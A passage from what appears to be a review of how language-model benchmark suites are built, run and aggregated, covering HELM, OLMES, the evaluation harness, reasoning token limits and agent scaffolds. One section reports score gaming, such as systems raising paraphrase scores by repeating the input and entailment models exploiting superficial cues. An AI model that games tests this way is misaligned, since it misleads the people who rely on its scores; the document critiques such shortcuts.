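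Choosing tasks from a taxonomy still requires judgement. Liang and colleagues could not test every combination of task and domain, so they tried to cover the tasks and the domains separately. A suite built this way can include both toxicity detection and text by a marginalised group without ever testing toxicity detection on that group's text. They also took their task list from a research conference, whose traditional tasks did not include writing advertising copy, even though companies were already selling language models for that use. Liang and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the uses of a technology before seeing what it can do.

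A dataset can fill a place in the taxonomy without measuring the task well. HELM covers summarisation with two long-established datasets, but Liang and colleagues found that automatic scores on both largely failed to reflect the quality differences they observed. They say they mostly assumed, rather than established, that HELM's datasets measure what they should.

### What a common suite gains

The clearest gain is in coverage. Before HELM, the average model had results on 17.9% of the 16 core scenarios, or about three, even counting results from any paper under any test conditions. Liang and colleagues raised this to 96.0%, or just over 15 scenarios, by running 30 models under the same conditions. If each model's results were scattered randomly across the scenarios, two models would have had an average of about 0.5 scenarios in common before HELM and 14.7 afterwards.

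Part of this increase comes from the choice of scenarios. Liang and colleagues measured the old coverage against their own list, which included several scenarios that nobody had run on any of these models, so another list would have given a different starting figure. But evaluation was fragmented. They found 405 datasets in the major papers on language models, yet the papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no datasets in common.

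A common suite also saves engineering work, because programmers only have to connect each model and each dataset to a shared interface once. HELM's 30 models and 42 scenarios then need 72 connections, compared with 1,260 if every pair needed its own script. The full evaluation took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time. That is an average of roughly $900 and 460 hours per scenario, although some scenarios needed much more than others. For about that much money and processor time, the builder of a new dataset gets directly comparable results for 30 models.

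Dense tables can also reveal facts that nobody had looked for. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 scored 74.4% on NarrativeQA, higher than the 67.4% of the best specialised system that Liang and colleagues knew of. Both the model and the dataset were already available. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the three most accurate models were the only ones whose errors on ambiguous questions followed common social stereotypes. These models date from 2022, so the findings are weak evidence about current ones, but a table that reported only accuracy could not show such a bias pattern for models of any age.

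A taxonomy also lets readers see what a suite lacks. Liang and colleagues list medicine, finance, education and customer service among the domains missing from HELM, along with every language except English. They admit that they overlooked one task, writing text from structured data. Other researchers can work from this list, whereas readers of GLUE would have to compile their own.

### Can any set of tasks stand for general ability?

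Researchers tend to treat a few influential benchmarks as stand-ins for broad problems and to interpret high scores on them as progress towards general ability. Raji and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no finite benchmark can support that interpretation, and they use GLUE and SuperGLUE as a case study. They object on the grounds of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its users claim it measures. They argue that "language understanding" is too vague for any dataset to measure progress towards it.

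Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the tasks are not a random sample. A pollster can generalise from 1,000 voters to an electorate because the electorate has known members and the pollster can draw from them at random. No such list of language tasks exists. Tasks enter a suite because somebody had built a dataset, volunteered a puzzle or attended a certain conference. A suite of 200 tasks is broader than a suite of nine, but nobody can calculate a margin of error for using its average score to estimate general ability.

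The best reply is to give up the general claim. A suite can still show that one model answers more exam questions than another under the same conditions, which is often what a researcher or buyer needs to know. Liang and colleagues take this position, saying that no suite can include every scenario and advising practitioners to choose the scenarios and metrics close to their own use before interpreting the results.

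This reply works only if the suite's name and headline number suggest an equally limited scope. Readers are more likely to remember a title like General Language Understanding Evaluation than a list of limitations inside the paper. The problem also extends beyond a few famous suites. In their review, Dhar and colleagues find a recurring complaint that researchers make broader claims than their test tasks support. In one of their examples, researchers judge multilingual word representations by whether they correctly match single words across two languages, which can misrepresent how useful those representations are in applications.

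### Whose preferences does a leaderboard follow?

A suite can test worthwhile tasks and still rank models in a way that does not suit the people who use them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, analyse this mismatch with the economic idea of utility, a number for the benefit that a consumer gets from a good. They treat the leaderboard as if it were a consumer and compare it with practitioners:

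leaderboard's utility = f(rank)

practitioner's utility = g(accuracy, size, speed, energy use, robustness, fairness, …)

They assume only that a better value on any input never lowers the utility, and do not need to know the exact form of f or g.

One difference is that a gain in accuracy counts on a leaderboard only when it changes a model's rank, whereas a user can benefit from any gain. In their example, a simple word-counting model scores 78% on some task, an older neural network 81% and a large modern model 92%. Many users would be glad of a small model that scores 85%, but it would rank low on a leaderboard full of large models, so developers who want a high rank have no reason to build it. Most of the models submitted to the leaderboard for SNLI, the entailment dataset, were large and scored above 85%.

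The resources needed to use a model are also missing from f. A model too large for a user to run has no value to that user but can still rank first. A model that fails on unfamiliar text or works badly for one group of people can also rank first if the test data do not expose the problem.

Developers have incentives other than leaderboards. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that developers built smaller models, such as DistilBERT, which was 40% smaller and 60% faster than the original BERT and kept 97% of its performance. They complain that the leaderboards did nothing to encourage this.

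Users want different things, so no single ranking can satisfy them all. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards require developers to report each model's size, speed and energy use, and let each user filter and reorder the models. Maintainers could also produce a ranking for a group with similar needs, such as programmers of multiplayer games, who care about delay. To learn how much delay matters to these programmers, maintainers could ask what they would pay to cut it from 200 to 100 milliseconds, or infer it from the models they choose, although companies seldom publish usage figures.

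HELM partly did this by reporting efficiency next to accuracy. Its results suggest that reporting efficiency is worthwhile, because only some of the 30 models in each scenario offered a sensible trade-off, meaning that no other model was at least as good on both measures and better on one. However, developers did not always disclose the information Liang and colleagues needed to calculate efficiency. A full table of scenarios and metrics for every model can also overwhelm readers. A suite can reduce this problem by publishing a few views of the table for named types of user, while keeping the full table available.

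### Narrow optimisation and independent checks

Once many developers aim at the same suite, some will find ways to raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez et al., 2025) describes a recent example from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. Meta submitted 27 private variants of Llama 4, which inflated the model's score and blurred the difference between the best-scoring variant and the public release. Developers can exploit static tests too. On many paraphrasing datasets, a system could raise its score by repeating the input.

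The same pressure exists without a common suite, since researchers already concentrate on a few popular datasets, as Koch and colleagues found. A trick that works on one dataset is unlikely to work on sixteen. Maintainers can also keep the test answers secret. Gevers and colleagues rate secret test sets as a solution to contamination and inconsistent testing, but not to superficial patterns in the items, because a model can exploit a pattern without having seen the test.

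A more serious worry is that a single suite would crowd out the independent datasets through which researchers discover each other's mistakes. In entailment, for example, MNLI was created because the sentences in the earlier SNLI came from only one kind of text. Other researchers then found that systems could partly solve such datasets from the word choice or length of the second sentence in each pair, without reading the first. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues built a set of sentence pairs on which simple grammatical rules of thumb give wrong answers, and models that had done very well on the usual entailment benchmarks failed on it. If everyone had used only SNLI, its scores would have kept rising and researchers would have had less reason to doubt them.

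A suite can include checks of this kind. HELM has some IMDB film reviews with small edits that change the correct answer, and one of the most accurate models lost more than eight points on them. But maintainers are likely to test only for flaws they have already thought of. The objection is a good reason to keep funding and publishing datasets outside the suite, and to admit a second dataset for an important task if different people built it in a different way. It does not show that researchers would be better off without common tests. McCoy and colleagues' result was striking because so many models had done well on a shared benchmark.

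### One task name, several measurements

Suite builders usually sort datasets by task, and readers may assume that all the datasets under "question answering" measure the same thing. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Subramonian, Yuan and colleagues (2023) examined this assumption for eight tasks by surveying 46 people who work in language processing. Respondents familiar with a task rated how clearly and consistently the field defines it, on a scale from 1 to 6. Average ratings ranged from 3.93 for entailment to 5.26 for machine translation, with sentiment analysis at 4.28. Individual ratings for entailment and sentiment analysis ranged from 2 to 6, so practitioners also disagreed about how well the field defines these tasks.

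They also read the papers behind the two to four benchmarks that respondents mentioned most often for each task, and recorded which abilities the builders said they wanted to test. Some of the differences are large:

| Task | Benchmarks | Shared aim | Aims stated for only one benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | XSum, CNN/DailyMail | Understanding the text | XSum: new wording, varied subjects. CNN/DailyMail: words not in the source |
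| Coreference | OntoNotes, Winograd Schema Challenge | None | OntoNotes: varied genres. Winograd: thinking, background knowledge, human-level accuracy |
| Named entities | CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes | None | CoNLL-2003: several languages, outside resources. OntoNotes: varied genres |
| Dependency parsing | Penn Treebank, Universal Dependencies | None | Penn Treebank: understanding, natural text. Universal Dependencies: many languages and genres |

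Subramonian and colleagues describe the benchmarks' stated aims as overlapping but often different. In their detailed lists, though, the two benchmarks for coreference have no aim in common, nor do the two for named entities or the two for parsing. An average of the two coreference scores would have no obvious meaning, because OntoNotes uses news and other ordinary text, while the Winograd Schema Challenge uses sentences in which the reader needs background knowledge to decide what one pronoun refers to.

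This evidence is limited because most of the respondents were academics, and authors do not always write down everything they want a benchmark to test. Stated aims also do not show what a dataset measures in practice. But HELM's scores support the same conclusion. TNLG v2 and Anthropic's model had similar accuracy on most scenarios, yet on Natural Questions without supporting documents, TNLG v2 scored 38.5% and Anthropic's model scored 28.7%. Both versions of Natural Questions count as question answering, but the one without documents depends on the facts a model has stored, while the one with documents also tests reading.

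Even identical tasks can have different answer keys. In both of HELM's versions of MS MARCO, a model ranks passages by how well they answer a search query. In the regular version, annotators marked about one relevant passage per query, and all others count as irrelevant. The TREC version has only 43 queries but more than 9,000 relevance judgments. A model that ranks a good but unmarked passage first loses credit in the regular version, but an annotator is more likely to have judged that passage in the TREC version.

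The answer to a single item can be doubtful too. One MNLI item pairs a rhetorical question about whether a woman's body is her most personal property with another about whether it is sacred property. Three of five annotators decided that the second question followed from the first, and two chose "neutral". Only the majority answer counts as correct, so a model that answers "neutral" gets no credit. Subramonian and colleagues add that the task's definition leaves it unclear whether a question can follow from anything.

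### Construct validity and what checklists can do

In these cases, people may disagree about what a task is, or agree on the task but measure it poorly. Entailment has the first problem, so the builders first have to say which kind of inference they mean. Machine translation is closer to the second. Respondents rated its definition the clearest of the eight but gave its metrics only 3.76, so a better metric would help.

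Subramonian and colleagues borrow several tests of construct validity from the social sciences. A maintainer can ask whether the items cover the whole ability, whether a model could score well by an unintended method, and whether the score is consistent with other accepted measurements. A benchmark can fail any one of these tests separately. Film reviews may cover too little of sentiment analysis, entailment items may reward word-matching, and ROUGE scores may not match people's opinions of the same summaries.

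Gevers and colleagues turned a survey of such flaws into a checklist of twelve criteria for building a benchmark. The criteria include defining the abilities a task requires, explaining where the labels came from, varying superficial features of the test items, and providing baselines and human scores. The researchers then applied the checklist to three well-known benchmarks. SuperGLUE met six of the twelve criteria and WinoGrande, a pronoun test, met five. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, met six of the ten that applied to it. None of the three came with detailed information about its annotators or allowed models to answer in their own words.

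The survey also rated 13 proposed remedies against eight kinds of flaw. It rated none as a full solution to the narrow choice of subject areas, and averaging over several benchmarks as only a partial one. Even a broad test such as MMLU can have narrow content. Gevers and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 84.9% of MMLU questions requiring geographic knowledge are about North America or Europe.

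A completed checklist shows that the builders considered a problem, but not that they solved it. SuperGLUE gets a tick for quality control whether that control caught most of the errors or only a few. Dhar and colleagues also compared 22 recurring concerns about evaluation with the checklists that research institutions use, and found that many were missing. Gevers and colleagues therefore suggest adding sets of difficult cases from real use, small enough for people to read every answer. If a benchmark is valid, models that do well on it should also do well on those cases. They leave building such sets to future research.

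### A procedure for accepting or rejecting a task

Maintainers can combine Subramonian and colleagues' questions for benchmark builders, Gevers and colleagues' checklist and HELM's taxonomy into a procedure for choosing tasks. For example, suppose a company offers a suite's maintainers 600 English customer-service calls, each with one reference summary, and proposes to score models with ROUGE.

1. Write down the claim. The proposers state in one sentence what a higher score will allow a reader to conclude, and name the task, the kind of text, the language and the user. "The model summarises calls well enough for the next employee to continue the case" is a claim that someone can test. "The model understands customers" is not. If the proposers cannot write such a sentence, reject the task.

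2. Find its place in the suite. Compare the claim with the taxonomy and with the claims of existing tasks, not just their names. The calls would fill a gap in HELM, which lacks customer service. A third set of news summaries would need a better reason, such as independent construction or a known flaw in the first two.

3. Check the answer key. Have several people answer about 100 items without seeing the key, and keep their individual answers. If they disagree often, accept more than one answer or narrow the task. For the calls, three employees might write quite different summaries that are all useful, in which case one reference is not enough.

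4. Look for shortcuts. Run trivial systems that see only part of the input, always choose the longest option or copy some of the text. If copying the last few lines of each call scores almost as well as a strong model, a high score does not support the claim.

5. Compare the score with other evidence. Ask intended users to rank the outputs of several models without knowing which model wrote them, and check whether the benchmark gives a similar ranking. HELM's experience with news summaries is a reason to expect trouble with ROUGE here.

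6. Check that the suite can run it. Look at the licence, personal information, running costs and whether the items are already on the web. The company would have to remove names and account numbers from the calls. It should also have enough items for the differences that matter. If users marked each summary as acceptable or not, a score of 50% on 600 calls would have a standard error of two points.

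7. Decide and publish the reasons. A task that passes every step can join the core. One that isolates a single skill or risk can go into a separate group, like HELM's targeted scenarios. If the task is useful but the measurement is poor, return it for repair. The calls would probably fall into this last group, and the maintainers would keep customer service on their list of gaps until the company found a better way to score the summaries.

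## Fixing the test procedure for different kinds of model

After choosing the tasks, maintainers have to decide how to run them. Some models can only continue a text, while others hold conversations, reason at length or operate software over hundreds of steps. Using a single procedure would be simplest, but one that suits one kind of model can make another score no better than chance.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and the tests they left behind

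GLUE and similar suites date from when researchers fine-tuned a model for each task, that is, trained it further on labelled examples. The rules had to fix the training examples, the test examples and the permitted labels. Scoring was easy because the classifier could output only those labels. Researchers could still choose how to train, which favoured teams that could afford many attempts.

Testers now give many of the same datasets to general-purpose models without training them on the task. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls such tests "retrofitted". Of the well-known benchmarks on its timeline, testers still usually run only MMLU and MATH (a set of competition problems) as the creators described. Many of the others have no official code for prompting a model, so each laboratory has had to invent a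 method, often without documenting it.

Testers can score even a yes-or-no test in different ways. BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task, asks questions about a passage. A tester can compare the probabilities a language model gives to "yes" and "no", but some software also divides each log probability by the number of letters in the answer, to avoid penalising long answers. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 and "no" a probability of 0.5, "no" is more probable, but ln 0.4 / 3 = −0.31 is higher than ln 0.5 / 2 = −0.35, so the software chooses "yes". Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found in *OLMES* that this advantage for the longer word slightly raised some models' BoolQ scores.

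### Base models: comparing letters or whole answers

A base model has been trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, so testers usually score it by probability. For a question q and a candidate answer a, the software adds up the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, as EleutherAI's harness did for MMLU in 2023, and picks the candidate with the highest total, log P(a | q). The tester can list the options in the prompt and compare only their letters, or leave the options out and compare the full text of each answer, which researchers call the cloze formulation.

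Biderman and colleagues tried both on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, without giving the models any solved examples:

| Model | Whole answers (cloze) | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by about 10 points when models are scored on whole answers and by more than 46 when they are scored on answer letters. Scoring on letters favours models that have learned how multiple-choice tests work, as the MMLU scores of weak models also suggested. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% on whole answers and 26.5% on letters. Biderman and colleagues suggest that if scoring on letters had been standard in 2020, researchers might have blamed the model's training data and wasted many hours of work and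 computing time.

Comparing whole answers, by contrast, understates the ability of strong models and cannot properly handle an option such as "none of the above". Gu and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge with letters but 69.0% with whole answers. They also tracked OLMo-7B-0424 through its training. Its letter-based MMLU score stayed at the level of guessing until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, while its whole-answer score was already rising.

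Published scores often don't show whether a model was tested on whole answers or on answer letters. Hugging Face's leaderboard reported 60.2% for Llama-3-8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge" using whole answers, while Meta reported 78.6% under the same name using letters. Llama-2-13B trailed Llama-3-8B by less than a point on the leaderboard but by 11 points in Meta's figures.

### OLMES and the Language Model Evaluation Harness

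OLMES, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a written standard for ten multiple-choice benchmarks. It requires testers to run both formulations and keep each model's better score. This lets a developer compare a small, half-trained model with a large finished one, although the two scores may come from different formulations.

The standard also specifies smaller details. Most prompts begin with "Question:" and end with "Answer:", and every benchmark has five fixed, hand-picked examples whose correct answers are spread across the options. Each option letter has a space before it, because many models encode "A" and " A" as different tokens. For most datasets with more than 1,500 items, testers use a fixed random sample of 1,000, but they run all 14,042 questions of MMLU.

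For whole answers, Gu and colleagues chose one way of adjusting the probabilities for each dataset:

- On BoolQ and WinoGrande, testers use the raw log probability.
- On MMLU and four others, they divide it by the number of characters.
- On ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, they subtract the log probability that the answer would have without the question, giving log P(a | q) − log P(a | "Answer:").

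The subtraction helps when a correct answer uses unusual words. Suppose a model gives "bathtub" a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0005 without it, while "whirlpool bath" gets 0.001 and 0.00001. "Bathtub" has the higher raw probability, but adding the question multiplies its probability by only 4 and that of "whirlpool bath" by 100, so the adjusted score favours "whirlpool bath". Gu and colleagues compared four methods on 15 models. Using their fixed choice instead of the best method for each model lowered the score by at most 1.1 points on any dataset.

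EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness has a different purpose. Its maintainers, who include Biderman and colleagues, leave the choice of benchmarks to the user but supply a default procedure for each. A configuration file names the data, the prompt, the kind of output to request, the filters that extract an answer and the metric. To choose the defaults, the maintainers work down a list:

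1. Follow the procedure that people who train models agree on.
2. Otherwise, follow a clear official implementation.
3. Otherwise, follow the procedure that people who evaluate models agree on.
4. Otherwise, choose among the common versions, preferring those in papers by model developers.

Biderman and colleagues put developers first partly because developers are hard to influence and often publish scores for models that nobody else can run. Outsiders then have to copy the developers' method to get comparable scores. This is practical, but it gives developers the most influence over how their own models are tested. Biderman and colleagues complain about this themselves, saying that developers "grade their own homework".

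These two standards still differ on how to average MMLU scores. Biderman and colleagues consider it correct to average over all questions, as the original code does, and say the choice can change results by several points. OLMES averages over the 57 subjects, and Gu and colleagues saw little difference in practice. Reports should therefore give the name and version of the standard with each score. The harness writes a version number for each task into its results file, and task maintainers can raise it when they change a prompt or scoring rule. One dataset can also have several entries. NVIDIA's *lm evaluation harness* catalogue lists both "arc_challenge" and "arc_challenge_chat", which adds conversation formatting and by default gives no solved examples.

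The original OLMES did not cover written answers or chat models. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute added tasks with written answers and tasks held back from development decisions. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the institute's later suite, OlmoBaseEval, which has 43 tasks. Developers use an easy set for decisions about small models and a main set for larger training runs, and they hold out four more benchmarks. A separate suite covers chat models. EleutherAI has also kept extending its harness. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) released version 0.4.12 in May 2026.

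### Chat models: finding the answer in the text

Developers train chat models on conversations in which special markers separate the user's words from the model's, and each family of models has its own markers. A plain-text prompt can therefore put a chat model at a disadvantage. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 304 models on Chinese tasks. They kept the content of each prompt fixed and used an adapter to put it into each model's own format.

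Many commercial services do not provide token probabilities, so testers have to score the text the model writes. The rule for extracting the answer from that text can then change the score by more than the difference between two models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and scored the same saved responses with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each response as the answer gave a score of 90.37%. Taking the number after a particular marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%.

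An extraction rule can also clash with the prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) describes a test on ARC-Challenge in which models were prompted to reason first, but the software read only the first character of the response. Models typically began with words such as "The" or "Let", so their scores collapsed. One repair was to add "Final answer:" after the reasoning and allow the model to produce only A, B, C or D. With the repairs tested, fewer than 3% of previously correct answers became wrong.

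Whether a suite should repair badly formatted answers depends on its purpose. A formatting error is a real failure if a program will read the model's output in practice, but it is noise if the suite measures scientific knowledge. Maintainers can publish both a strict and a lenient score, as the Evaluation Harness does for GSM8K. Because reasoning models often don't follow the requested format, some researchers use a second language model to extract the answer from the output. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) uses a small Qwen model for this. The second model's version and prompt then become part of the test procedure.

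### Reasoning models: token limits and effort

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they need room to finish. Verma changed only the maximum number of tokens in Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses, with its separate thinking mode apparently off:

| Token limit | Accuracy | Responses cut off by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
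| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

In another run with thinking mode on, the model used all 256 tokens allowed on reasoning, leaving none for an answer, and scored 8.4%. Giving every model the same limit therefore favours models that write less. Verma recommends using a separate set of items to raise the limit until almost no responses are cut off and the score stops rising. The tester should then publish the limit, the response lengths, the share cut off and the stopping rules.

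The test procedure also needs to specify the inference engine, the program that runs the model. Verma reports that Pape and colleagues ran one reasoning model on five engines with the same weights, prompts, settings and hardware, and its highest and lowest GSM8K scores differed by 16.6 points.

Developers also offer effort settings, which control how much a model reasons. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) published these results for its index of nine tests:

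| Model and effort | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |

Opus 5.5's scores at its two settings differ by 23 points, while the best scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol differ by only 3. Matching effort labels is also a poor way to treat models equally, because "max" costs eight times as much for Opus 5.5 as for Sol. The effect of effort varies with the tasks. Sol's scores at different efforts spanned 10 points on the previous version of the index and 20 on the new one.

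An August 2025 update to EleutherAI's harness lets testers remove a model's reasoning text before scoring, according to the *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025). Otherwise, an extraction rule might pick up a number or letter from the reasoning instead of the final answer.

### Agents: the scaffold as part of the test

The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard built one scaffold, CORE-Agent, so that it could compare models on CORE-Bench Hard under equal conditions. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then ran several Claude models with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code. The team gives the results in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*:

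| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

The team had assumed that models and scaffolds were loosely coupled, so that one scaffold would be fair to all models. It offers two possible explanations for the results. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. According to the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the Opus 4.5 run cost $87 with Claude Code, while the two 42% runs with CORE-Agent cost $153 to $169, so higher spending does not explain Claude Code's result.

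*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect on a corrected version with 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent and 94.9% in Codex CLI, OpenAI's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. Opus leads by 49 points when both models use CORE-Agent, but GPT-5.4 leads by one task when each model uses its developer's scaffold. Reasoning settings also differed between some of these runs, so the scaffold may not explain the whole difference.

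The run records show part of the cause. In CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 took 56% of its answers from images of figures, compared with 1% in Codex. It often did this after giving up on the paper's original code, and these fallback answers were right only about half the time. Equal scores can also hide differences. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, an open-source scaffold, but the two runs had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks.

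Other benchmarks may depend on the scaffold more than CORE-Bench does. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent model rankings are across scaffolds. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web, though the second estimate is very uncertain (interval 0.004 to 0.577). Small tests can also exaggerate the scaffold's effect. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks from τ-bench by 0.267, or four tasks, but repeating a run with the same scaffold could move a score by two tasks.

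A suite that tests agents has to fix or report the scaffold's version, the tools, internet access, and the step and time limits. In one run by Nadgir and colleagues, Opus 4.6 computed the right value, but the 45-minute limit expired before the software collected the answer. Snorkel AI lists the scaffold, its version and the effort level for every row of a coding leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of checkpoints at extra-high effort for $3.87 each and 14.8% at medium effort for $1.33. The rows also show that the two runs used different versions of Codex, so effort was not the only difference.

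### Identical conditions or each model's best

Maintainers can run every model under identical conditions or give each one its best conditions within a stated budget. Identical conditions are easier to reproduce and prevent a tester from tuning one model more carefully than another, but they favour models that resemble those the prompt or scaffold was designed for. Best conditions are closer to what a customer would get, but they favour developers who invest in tuning and make it harder to tell whether a good result comes from the model or its scaffold.

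Few suites follow either approach completely. Artificial Analysis promises "identical conditions" in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, but sets the temperature to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value. It limits ordinary models to 16,384 output tokens and allows each reasoning model its own maximum. This is a sensible compromise because the company uses the same rule to choose every model's settings.

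A general suite can extend that compromise. The items, answer key, grading, permitted tools and budget should be the same for every model. Conversation format, temperature and effort can vary under a published rule. For agents, the best evidence is two scores, one from a common scaffold and one from the scaffold the developer recommends. If maintainers can run only one, the common scaffold is better for research on models, and the recommended scaffold is better for buyers.

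The budget needs a unit that is comparable across models. Tokens are not comparable, because models split text differently and token prices differ. Dollars are more useful to buyers, but prices change, so the record should include both tokens and dollars. In Artificial Analysis' figures, $1.30 per task could buy a score of 55 from GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort or 35 from Opus 5.5 at low effort. A buyer with no spending limit would get the highest score from Opus.

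Testers should also use items outside the test to choose the best settings, because the highest of several test scores is partly luck. A model that guesses at random on the 1,172 questions of ARC-Challenge has an expected score of about 25%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Keeping the better of two independent runs, much as OLMES keeps the better of two formats, would raise the expected score by about 0.7 points. Keeping the best of 20 would raise it by about 2.4 points.

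### A minimal procedure statement

AutomationBench-AA tests whether an agent can complete office work in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. Each task has objectives the agent should achieve and guardrails it must not break. An agent that updates every sales record correctly but breaks a guardrail by emailing the wrong customer would get no credit for the task.

The statement below describes Artificial Analysis' procedure, except for its last two rows, which a suite should add. The standard error is an upper limit for a score of 78%, the highest in the October results.

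| Field | AutomationBench-AA |
|---|---|
| Data | Version 1.0.6, private held-out split, 657 tasks in six business areas |
| Prompt | Instructions without solved examples |
| Model settings | Temperature 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless the developer recommends another value |
| Output limit | 16,384 tokens for ordinary models, the developer's maximum for reasoning models |
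| Scaffold and tools | AutomationBench's own environment, in which the model finds and calls the programs' interfaces |
| Budget | One run per task, at most 50 turns |
| Failures | Up to 30 retries if the model's service fails; a task that ends in an error scores 0 |
| Scoring | Programs check the final state; 0 if the agent breaks any guardrail, otherwise the share of objectives completed |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of at most 1.6 points |
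| Record for each run | Exact model version, effort level, service, software version, date, tokens, cost, and share of tasks stopped by a limit |

If the maintainers later allow 100 turns, an unchanged model may complete more objectives, so they should give the procedure a new version number and keep the old scores under the old number.

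## Combining many scores into one ranking

Once maintainers have run the models, they have a table of scores, but most readers want to know which model comes first. To rank the models, the maintainers have to reduce each model's scores to one number. Reasonable formulas for this can put different models first, even when every score in the table is correct.

### Averages

Suppose a suite has n tasks and sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on task j. The plain average, which GLUE, SuperGLUE and BIG-bench all use, is

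average of model i = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … + sᵢₙ) / n.

A model's average score does not depend on which other models were evaluated. But averaging gives a point on one task the same weight as a point on any other, which makes little sense if one score is an accuracy and another measures overlap with a reference translation. Even when tasks share a metric, points may be easier to gain on some than on others. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) notes that an average then rewards progress on the easier tasks more.

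A few tasks can also dominate an average. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) give an example from Atari video games, where researchers express a program's score relative to a human player's. Programs score orders of magnitude higher than people on a few games, such as Atlantis. These scores dominate the average, so researchers had begun to report the median instead.

Percentage scores may not be comparable, because testers can produce them by different rules. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on one benchmark with answer extraction and 86.6% with probability scoring. If a suite uses answer extraction for some tasks and probability scoring for others, its average depends partly on which method the maintainers used for each task.

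A score of 50% is no better than guessing on a yes-no test but may be respectable on a test with open answers. Maintainers can allow for this by rescaling each score before they average:

rescaled score = (sᵢⱼ − cⱼ) / (uⱼ − cⱼ).

Here cⱼ is the score expected from guessing and uⱼ is the highest achievable score, which may be below 100% if the answer key has errors. Suppose model X scores 90% on a yes-no test and 40% on an open-answer test, while Y scores 75% and 57%. Y has the higher plain average, 66 to 65. After rescaling with a ceiling of 100%, X scores 80 and 40, while Y scores 50 and 57, so X has the higher average, 60 to 53.5.

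Rescaling doubled every difference on the yes-no test, which has the same effect on the ranking as doubling that test's weight. The method therefore assumes that the distance from the guessing score to the ceiling is worth the same on every task. Maintainers also have to estimate the ceiling.

Dehghani and colleagues mention the geometric mean as another alternative:

geometric mean = (sᵢ₁ × sᵢ₂ × … × sᵢₙ)^(1/n).

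With this formula, a rise from 10% to 20% counts as much as a rise from 40% to 80%. Multiplying all the scores on a task by a constant does not affect the ranking, but a model that scores zero on one task gets zero overall.

### Win rates and average ranks

The builders of HELM chose a method that needs no common unit. Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *HELM Lite*, call averaging different metrics "dubious semantically" and rank models by mean win rate instead. For m models,

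win rate of model i = (number of tasks on which i beats k, summed over every other model k) / (n(m − 1)).

This is the chance that model i beats a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task. Other suites sort the models on each task and average their positions. Without ties, both methods give the same order, because

average rank = m − (m − 1) × win rate.

The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, also gives this order, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, point out.

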